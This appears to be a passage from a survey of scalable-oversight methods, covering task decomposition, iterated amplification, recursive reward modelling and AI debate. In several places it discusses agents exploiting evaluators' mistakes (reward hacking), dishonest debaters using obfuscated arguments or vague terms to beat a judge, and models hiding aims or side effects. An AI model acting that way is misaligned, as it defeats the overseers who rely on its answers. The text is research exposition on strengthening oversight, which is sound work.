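In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used decomposition to train a model to summarise books. A labeller would need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. A program therefore cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. At each stage, labellers either wrote a summary or chose the better of two, referring only to the passage or group of earlier summaries being summarised. Collecting feedback on whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of feedback.

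To test the result, the researchers took 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and more than 15% scored a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

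Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because mistakes lower in the tree carried through to the top. Training on the entire tree was no better than training on one small branch at the start of each book. But the tree made mistakes easier to trace, because a reader who doubted a statement in the final summary could follow it down to the original passage.

The study is one of the more realistic tests of oversight by decomposition, because people who had not read the books supplied the training signal and people who had read them checked the outcome. But it does not test the hardest part, working out which questions to ask, because a program split the text by length.

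### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

Decomposition may also make a model's reasoning easier to trust. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. A judge who checks unfaithful reasoning may approve every step and still learn little about the answer.

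*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting an early Claude model to reason. In chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one continuous text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered sub-questions, again in one text. In factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. For example, it would find out whether one band formed before another by asking for each band's founding date separately.

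The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed, since a model that relies on its reasoning should be sensitive to such mistakes. They also told the model that they thought a particular wrong answer was correct, and measured how much its accuracy dropped.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Decomposition in separate contexts |
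|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing sub-questions made the model rely more on its reasoning, but only answering them in separate contexts made it less vulnerable to the wrong suggestion. This makes sense, because a model that never sees the suggestion cannot shape a sub-answer to fit it. The suggestion still had some effect, probably because the model saw the original question again when it combined the answers. Using separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because some sub-questions made no sense on their own.

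These results concern one old model, and no one could observe its true reasoning directly. The experiment mainly tested whether the steps a judge reads are the ones that determine the model's answer, which is a condition for oversight. It tested capability only secondarily and did not test oversight itself.

### Models that call themselves

Since 2025, researchers have used decomposition to get language models to complete more work. Meyerson and colleagues applied their voting method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier experiments, single models usually failed with more than five or six disks. The voting system correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 disks. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and the model produced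 one move. The system took the first answer to lead by three votes and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to accompany confused reasoning.

Most steps needed only a few votes, although one took 18 rounds. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never went wrong on the same step, so the errors were close to independent. Few real tasks are likely to be so convenient. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the model only had to follow instructions. The result shows that voting can keep a very long process on track. This is a result about capability, because nobody had to judge an answer they could not have worked out themselves.

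In other systems the model decides how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long document outside the model and let the model write programs that call further models on parts of it. On a test involving nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58.0 with one level of calls to the smaller GPT-5 mini, and 76.0 with up to three levels.

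More levels did not always help. On a related task, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three. The model often made programming mistakes, which spread through the extra levels. The choice of sub-questions also mattered. On a set of long mathematics problems, recursion cut GPT-5.2's score from 26.0 to 5.6, but hints about how to split the problems raised it to 32.0.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that some computations that fit in a recursive model's short working text would require an exponentially longer text from a model that keeps everything in one place. The recursive model solves each sub-problem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer, discarding the working. Researchers score these systems against known answers, so the results also measure capability. Using such a system for oversight would require keeping the working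 so that a judge could check the steps for mistakes.

### Objections and replies

Some problems may require an insight that people can't reach by working on separate parts of the problem. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs guided by strong players. The game doesn't settle the question, because the team voted on whole moves instead of dividing the analysis into self-contained questions. Still, it is hard to see how a thousand people with ten minutes each would arrive at an idea that takes years of immersion in a subject.

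Christiano and colleagues reply that the copies need not work at the same time, so one can build on what another has finished. They also argue that decomposition doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only slightly better than one, their answers are still worth learning from, and the trained model may find its own, more holistic way of reaching them. But they acknowledge that their experiments, which used simple computational problems and a program that did the splitting, provide no evidence about whether people can split up realistic tasks.

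The course summary defends decomposition more modestly, arguing that it can help people check an answer even if decomposition could never have produced that answer. This defence applies only to answers that come with an explanation, which the antiques dealer's hunch lacks.

Lost context is a more practical problem. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The book-summarising model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had a similar problem with a review that called a film's characters "kids" and "brats". They accepted the claim that the characters were at high school, although the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The evidence against the claim was spread across the review, and no short quotation captured it.

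Helpers can receive more context. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave their model summaries of the earlier parts of the book, but they doubt that such fixes will always be enough. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so someone reading only the summaries would miss the theme.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) discusses another option, which is to let models handle the sub-questions they are confident about and send the rest to people. This saves human effort but leaves confident mistakes unchecked. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the task whole and divides the supervision by expertise. Each specialist rules out answers within their own field, much as a cardiologist might rule out a heart problem without knowing what is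 wrong with the patient.

Finally, each sub-question can look harmless even when the whole is not. The bus-lane report could mislead by leaving out the districts where deaths rose, even if every figure in it were accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites a 2026 experiment in which delegating sub-questions helped with factual and reading tasks but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-questions helped establish what a conversation was about, but none addressed whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

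One remedy is to tell every helper the purpose of the overall question, but then the steps are no longer self-contained, and knowing the purpose may give helpers the bias that separate contexts are supposed to keep out. Someone higher in the tree could instead check the answers together for signs of deception, but this works only if the answers still contain the suspicious details.

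## Iterated amplification: training a model on decomposed answers

To settle one question about the bus-lane report, the official needed 1,093 answers and about 182 hours of other people's time. The next question would take as much work again. Iterated amplification moves this work into training. A model learns to give directly the answer that a person would reach by splitting the question into parts and consulting copies of the model. The improved model then helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the learning step distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower system.

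Each cycle runs only one level of the tree. If the model can already answer the three sub-questions below the official's question, the official asks the model those, combines the answers and finishes in ten minutes. After training on many such examples, the model can answer the official's question without help.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the model $X$ and the human expert $H$. The amplified system, written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, is $H$ working with several copies of $X$. $H$ receives a question $Q$, puts a sub-question $Q_1$ to $X$ and gets an answer $A_1$. After a fixed number $k$ of sub-questions, $H$ gives a final answer $A$. The full record is

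$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$$

$X$ needs far more training examples than a person could supply this way, so a second model, $H'$, learns to imitate $H$. It has to learn only which sub-questions $H$ asks and how $H$ combines the answers, which takes fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions. Four processes run at the same time:

1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with help from $X$, and the system records what $H$ does.
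2. $H'$ trains on these records to predict $H$'s sub-questions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and answers many more questions with help from $X$.
4. $X$ trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, learning to give $A$ when it sees only $Q$.

$H$ has to keep supplying examples because the answers $H$ receives change as $X$ improves. At first $X$ answers at random, and $H$ can handle only questions that need no help. $X$ learns those, which lets $H$ answer slightly harder ones.

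The procedure never uses an answer key. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, used a similar loop in which it searched for better moves, then trained to choose them with less searching. But the rules of Go determine who won, while in iterated amplification the standard for a good answer comes only from $H$'s choices about what to ask and how to weigh the replies.

### One question, two rounds

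Suppose a machine shuffles a deck the same way every time. It moves the card in position 1 to position 4, the card in 4 to 2, the card in 2 to 7, and the card in 7 to 5. Where does the card from position 1 end up after four shuffles? $H$ can look up where a single shuffle sends the card in any one position, and knows that four shuffles are the same as two shuffles done twice.

In the first round, $H$ cannot yet answer the four-shuffle question, because the untrained $X$ replies with nonsense when $H$ asks where two shuffles send position 1. But $H$ can answer two-shuffle questions by looking up two single shuffles. For example, position 1 goes to 4 and then to 2, and position 2 goes to 7 and then to 5. $X$ trains on many answers like these.

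In the second round, $H$ asks again where two shuffles send position 1, and $X$ now answers 2. $H$ then asks where two shuffles send position 2, and $X$ answers 5. So the answer to the original question is 5, and $X$ trains to give it without the intermediate steps before moving on to eight shuffles.

If $\sigma(x)$ is the position that one shuffle sends $x$ to, the rule is

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

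with one extra lookup for odd numbers. Each round doubles the number of shuffles that $X$ can handle, so five rounds are enough for any number up to 63. Running the whole tree for 63 shuffles would take 63 lookups every time. $X$ sees the machine's complete table, while $H$ and $H'$ see only the entries they look up. The table varies during training, so $X$ has to learn a general method instead of memorising one machine.

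### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on this problem and four others:

- working out a variable whose definition depends on other variables
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
- finding the label that belongs to a point's connected group

For comparison, they trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification also learned all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown.

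Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to $H$, depending on the task, because $H'$ produced the rest of the training data. If a person took ten minutes for each call or worked example, 24,000 calls would take 4,000 hours and ten million examples would take more than 1.6 million hours. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decompositions than their toy problems did.

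Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training pair, the system called $X$ and $H'$ between 3 and 10 times each. $X$ then trained on the pair about ten times, so producing the pair took roughly as much computation as training on it.

The "human" in this experiment was a scripted algorithm. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that a real person would have introduced complications, and that the company planned to involve people later. With a script that always split questions sensibly and lookups that always returned the truth, the experiment shows that a model can learn stably, without an answer key, from a target that depends on its own answers. It does not test whether $H'$ could learn the messier decompositions that people produce.

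The training questions were also unusually easy to choose. They must cover every sub-question that $H$ might ask, or $X$ will be a poor helper. The sub-questions for shuffles are smaller versions of the original question, whereas those for a transport plan could be about anything from interest rates to landscape.

### Recursive reward modelling

A model can also learn from the amplified system without copying its answers. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a variant in which helpers assist with evaluation instead of answering. Developers train a first agent, $A_1$, with ordinary human feedback. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, $A_2$. Once trained, $A_2$ helps evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

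Suppose developers want to train an agent to write fantasy novels. It would be too slow for a user to read a whole novel for every training score. Helper models could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so developers can train the helpers first. The user then scores the novel using the helpers' reports.

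The method relies on evaluation being easier than production. It also needs a complete list of things to evaluate, because training may push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. For example, if no helper checks for plagiarism, an agent could score highly with a stolen plot. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another point out what is missing.

Recursive reward modelling can produce work that the user and helpers could not have produced, because they only have to recognise good work. But an agent trained to get high scores may also learn to exploit the evaluators' mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. An agent trained to imitate the amplified system's answers has less incentive to do this.

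More recent work supports the idea that a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. The critiques improved the strong model's performance, both immediately and through training. However, the researchers chose which critiques to train on by measuring outcomes and applying rubrics, which may not be possible for the hardest questions.

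### What the scheme needs

The case for trusting the final model resembles a proof by induction. The starting model must be trustworthy, and each round of distillation must preserve that trustworthiness even though it discards the steps behind the answers. A human with helpers must also do better than a helper alone, or $X$ has nothing to learn from the amplified system.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied how repeatedly training a model on its own outputs affects its character. They gave models traits such as sycophancy or misanthropy, then trained each generation on text from the one before. When each generation started again from the original model, the traits usually held steady or faded. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model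 to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's.

This is some reassurance that small flaws won't automatically grow over generations, but fading is a problem if the trait is honesty. The experiment also had no amplification step, so it does not show what happens when copies of a model combine their work between generations.

### Yudkowsky's objections

A system of helpers may be untrustworthy even if every helper in it is trustworthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pressed this point in a 2018 exchange with Christiano, which MIRI published as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

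Yudkowsky imagines workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working when the day ends. He asks whether a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a neural network training method that depends on advanced calculus. He thinks they could do it only by following instructions they don't understand, like a person who answers letters in Chinese by applying rules to the symbols. Their good intentions would then not influence the result, because they could not tell whether it was being used for good or evil.

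Christiano replied that systems become misaligned when something in them searches hard for the wrong thing. The plan is to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of searching, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. Christiano agreed that a crowd of well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful search, and that the scheme would then fail. Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that experiments on simple tasks could help settle it.

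A second group of objections concerns imitation. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about the proposal's use of imitation because an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the original. Ordinary training doesn't provide this assurance. For example, it is easy to test that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. An exact imitation of a human programmer would avoid this problem, but an inexact one might not. Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, so any AI that could do it would already be dangerously powerful.

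Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said the approach did not depend on it. The aim was for an imperfect copy to lose competence but not safety, which would require two further tools. An amplified overseer, smarter than the model in training, would inspect that model's internal reasoning for hidden side effects. Other techniques would search for situations in which the model might behave badly. Christiano described both as hard, unsolved problems and said that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him the approach was doomed.

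They also discussed the early idea of training a million different predictors and comparing their outputs to expose the dishonest ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one was almost hopeless. He had become more optimistic about verifying and understanding models instead.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme did not work in its existing form but was worth funding. The training loop alone cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden aims, so the scheme depends on Christiano's two additional tools to address that problem.

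### The same loop in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use similar loops with language models, generally to make the models more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) outlines the simplest version, in which developers let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the final answer without that reasoning, and repeat. In *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), Deep Cogito applied what it calls "iterated distillation and amplification" to models with up to 671 billion parameters. The largest model performed about as well as the latest DeepSeek R1 while using 60% shorter reasoning. Deep Cogito does not describe a step in which a person splits up questions.

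*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) matches the 2018 algorithm more closely. A single model divides a research task among copies of itself, judges the results and revises the division of labour. The researchers then remove the instructions about who does what and train the model on the best records of the team's work.

They ran two cycles and had two stronger models compare the results on three new tasks. The stronger models preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of judgments after the first cycle and 69.9% after the second. The trained model's agreement with the stronger models rose from 73% to 93%, so by this standard it also became a better judge, though all these models could share a blind spot. No $H$ takes part in the cycles, so the model's own preferences determine what counts as good work.

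Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, have a model solve a problem, then solve it again with its previous attempt in view. Suppose each new attempt corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. If these rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards

$$\frac{f}{f+b}$$

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the rates were 3.84% and 1.96%, which implies a limit of about 65%. The model's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.6% over ten further attempts. The formula makes the third condition precise, since it shows that another attempt raises accuracy only while it fixes more answers than it spoils.

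The researchers also trained models on their improved attempts. Training and repeated attempts together raised accuracy on competition mathematics by an average of 13.9 percentage points across three small models. The researchers prove, under idealised assumptions, that after $n$ rounds of the basic training method, a model's first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt number $n+1$. Training therefore brings the model closer to the limit of what the original could reach through repeated attempts, but the theorem does not imply that it can exceed that limit.

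*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) found a similar limit when testing a model on puzzles about transforming strings of text. Training the model on its own verified solutions helped in each round. But when the original and trained models each had many tries per puzzle, the original overtook the trained one in every run. This suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use without adding new ones.

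*LADDER* (2025) reports a larger gain. A model with 3 billion parameters generated progressively simpler versions of calculus problems, learned to solve those, and then worked up to the harder ones. Its score on undergraduate integration problems rose from 2% or less to 82%, which the researchers say is well beyond what repeated sampling achieves. Both studies relied on automatic checks of the solutions, whereas iterated amplification is meant to work without such checks.

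Another option is to train a model only to split up the work. Zhang and colleagues built recursive language models, which call other models on parts of a document. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of a much larger model doing this. Like $H'$, the small model learned to divide up the work, and its performance improved substantially. It still has to run the tree for each question, so this approach saves much less computation than distillation, but it leaves intermediate steps that a judge could inspect.

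## Debate: two models argue before a human judge

Decomposition and amplification both rely on a person to think of the right sub-questions. Debate gives much of this job to a second model, which is rewarded for exposing mistakes in the first model's statements. Irving and colleagues developed debate in 2018 while trying to understand amplification better.

### The rules

Researchers usually call the two models Alice and Bob. They can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. A debate has five rules:

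1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses. Training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the debater that said "the most useful true thing".

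The rules don't force either model to lie. Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In experiments, however, researchers often assign one model a true answer and the other a false one to see whether the true answer wins.

A debater can win by proving a single flaw in its opponent's argument, which keeps debates short. In a debating contest between people, a speaker loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. A debater who changes the subject loses. In the holiday example, Bob answered Alice's "Alaska" with "Bali". If Alice then suggests Hawaii instead of finding a problem with Bali, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

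### The central claim

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, and says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when they played informally, but they did not run a formal experiment.

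If the claim is true, they hope that both models will tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither model could do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that ordinary training can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

The outcome of a debate depends heavily on the judge. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe (belief bias), so if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge believes, Bob may be unable to win. The judge may also have to check steps in a subject they have never studied. Suppose a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long comes down to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. A judge with basic mathematical knowledge could check this without knowing what a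 free functor is, but it is uncertain how reliably people can do so.

The central claim also depends on evidence that nobody can fake. The liar in the photograph game lost because the judge could see the pixel's real colour. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can ever look at the coin. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence are also hard to debate, because one flaw may not defeat them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

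### One path through the tree

In a debate about the bus-lane report and its 1,093 questions, Alice says the report supports its conclusion, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice answers the three sub-questions, and Bob has to say which answer is wrong. Bob picks the second, that the lanes caused the fall in deaths. Alice defends it by answering the three questions beneath it, and Bob picks one of those answers. After six steps they reach the table on page 212. Alice says Mill Road had the same speed limit in both years, Bob says it didn't, and the judge checks the table.

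If Alice's first answer is wrong, then either one of the three supporting answers is wrong or the three together don't establish the conclusion. Bob can point to whichever it is. The same is true at every level, so Bob can always lead the judge to a visible mistake by knowing the whole tree. If Alice is right at every level, there is no mistake to find. The judge reads seven questions, including the original, which takes 70 minutes at ten minutes each, instead of 182 hours.

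Debate can also catch an omission that decomposition would miss. If Alice's list of other possible causes leaves out speed limits, Bob can win by mentioning them. Irving and colleagues therefore expect debate to work better than basic amplification when good sub-questions are too hard for people to find.

A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only if strong debaters chose it. An amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching a single game, because each professional exploits the other's mistakes. A game between two beginners is much weaker evidence about whether the opening move was good.

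### From NP to PSPACE

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can measure how much debate expands the range of questions a judge can decide. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For an input of size 100, $n^3$ is a million steps, which a computer can finish almost instantly. An exponential procedure that takes $2^n$ steps would need about 40,000 years for the same input, even at a billion billion steps per second.

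Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a polynomial-time procedure $H$. If one model supplies a proof, this judge can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, but it cannot easily rule out that a better answer exists.

In a debate, Bob looks for the better answer. If Alice makes a statement $x$ and Bob replies with $y$, then Alice can win when

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q,x,y)$$

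In words, there is some statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Longer debates add more turns:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas like this cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and computer scientists generally believe it is much larger. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

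Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question without doing most of the work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half, and they continue:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
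|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 49 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 7. The judge has checked six additions and one number. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 steps.

The same method works for a long computation. Alice states the contents of the computer's memory at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. Repeating this about 30 times narrows a billion steps to one.

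### What "optimal play" hides

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes. For example, to pick the half of a trillion numbers whose primes were miscounted, Bob has to know how many primes are in each half. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original scheme assumes an honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps.

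A weaker Bob might know that the conclusion about bus lanes is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. If only one of the 729 leaves is wrong, six random choices have a 1 in 729 chance of reaching it. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Later protocols need less computing power but work only for some kinds of question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which Alice loses if Bob can show that a claim depends too heavily on small errors in its sub-claims.

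Halving a computation also assumes that each step has one correct result. In a simulation with random events, such as an epidemic, Alice could choose how each event turns out. Each person's escape from infection might be plausible even if the overall outcome is extremely improbable, so Bob could not point to any single wrong step. The 2023 protocols also cover systems that involve chance.

Finally, training has to find the optimal strategies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest and forget how to expose lies, so a model that starts lying again wins. In practice, models will at best come close to optimal play, and debaters that do so may not be close to honest. The researchers call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE.

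### The digit experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 were too weak for useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only four or six pixels.

The researchers first trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels from the pen strokes. In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. In the main version, the liar committed to one false digit at the start, and the judge chose whichever of the two claimed digits fitted the pixels better. In a harder version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

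| Pixels shown | Correct with random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Part of the gain in the last column comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. But the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked. The version without commitment is a fairer comparison, and honesty still helped there. With four pixels, though, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time.

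In the main version, most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8. The honest player could have disproved this by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let players show only pixels from the pen strokes.

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. No model learned to debate, and the researchers decided in advance which side would be honest. The experiment shows that a weak judge can do better when opponents choose the evidence, but it did not use human judges or test whether training makes debaters honest.

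### Cross-examination

The digit experiment showed how much a liar gains when it can change its claim. A team at OpenAI ran into the same problem in 2019, when people debated tricky physics questions. The dishonest debater would use a vague phrase and decide what it meant only after seeing which part of the argument the honest debater attacked.

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three of them are between 0 and 5, and two are between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Either defence works by itself, but together they count 5 twice.

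Bob could easily ask what "between" means here. Clarifying a term was harder in a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, where "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. Explaining why this mattered could take more text than the judge had time to read.

Cross-examination lets Bob question copies of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate and don't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so they can't adjust their definitions to avoid the attack. Bob might ask which range includes the number 5. If the copies agree, Bob can attack whichever claim their answer makes false, either one of the counts or the assumption that the ranges don't overlap. If they disagree, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that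 a debater quotes.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Bob can hold Alice to a record far too long for any judge to read, because he can ask copies of her about any single entry.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed going back to the earlier round, settling the definition and replaying the debate from there. They also worried that if cross-examination were used to train models, a debater might find ways to remain evasive. The game rewards a debater for coordinating with some copies of itself while being unpredictable to others, so it may have no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

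### How little a judge can read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem $f$, written $DQC(f)$, as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does. The count includes bits of both the question and the transcript.

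The number can be small because the debaters can do the judge's own checking. Suppose the judge would normally run a program over the whole transcript. Any such program can take the form of a circuit with $m$ gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then the gate's two inputs and its output. This gives

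$$DQC(f) \le \log_2 m + 3$$

The judge needs to read about 23 bits for a program with a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, because Alice must commit to every step before Bob chooses one to challenge.

Their main theorem is

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

where $n$ is the number of bits in the question. The notation $O(\log n)$ means that the amount of reading grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of $n$, so doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of bits. The "/poly" means that the judge may also use a reference sheet of polynomial length, which is the same for every question of a given length. According to the theorem, any problem that an efficient debate can decide needs only this small amount of reading, and a judge who reads so little can decide no other problems.

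If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. For a million-bit question, this minimum is about 20 bits, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 20 as the approximate number needed. Their method would need about 63 bits if the checking program had $n^3$ gates. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

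*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) showed that a judge who uses a little randomness needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. That count excludes what the judge reads of the question, which the 2026 measure includes.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone knows the judge's program and that the judge never makes a mistake, so it does not show that a real judge could settle a hard question in a few seconds. Alice may also have to write an enormous transcript. The right answer must follow from a fixed function that everyone knows, which is rarely the case for health advice or a transport plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power or judges whose workings are hidden, and whether debates between real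 language models are as efficient.

### Whether a model can learn from the verdicts

A debate can certify an answer if the correct side has a winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existence of such a strategy does not show that a model can learn to give the answer. A model in training has to find out from the verdicts which arguments convince the judge.

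They also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be the raw computing power that the PSPACE result assumes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in the worst case. They think it can probably do this because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

In each round of this framework, a Proposer predicts the answer to a new yes-or-no question and argues for it, and a Responder argues against it. The judge then gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face. For every question, the correct answer has a winning line of argument, but the verdict may be wrong if the debaters argue badly. A prediction counts as a mistake if it differs from the true answer, which the debaters never see. Learning succeeds if the total number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, however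 many rounds there are.

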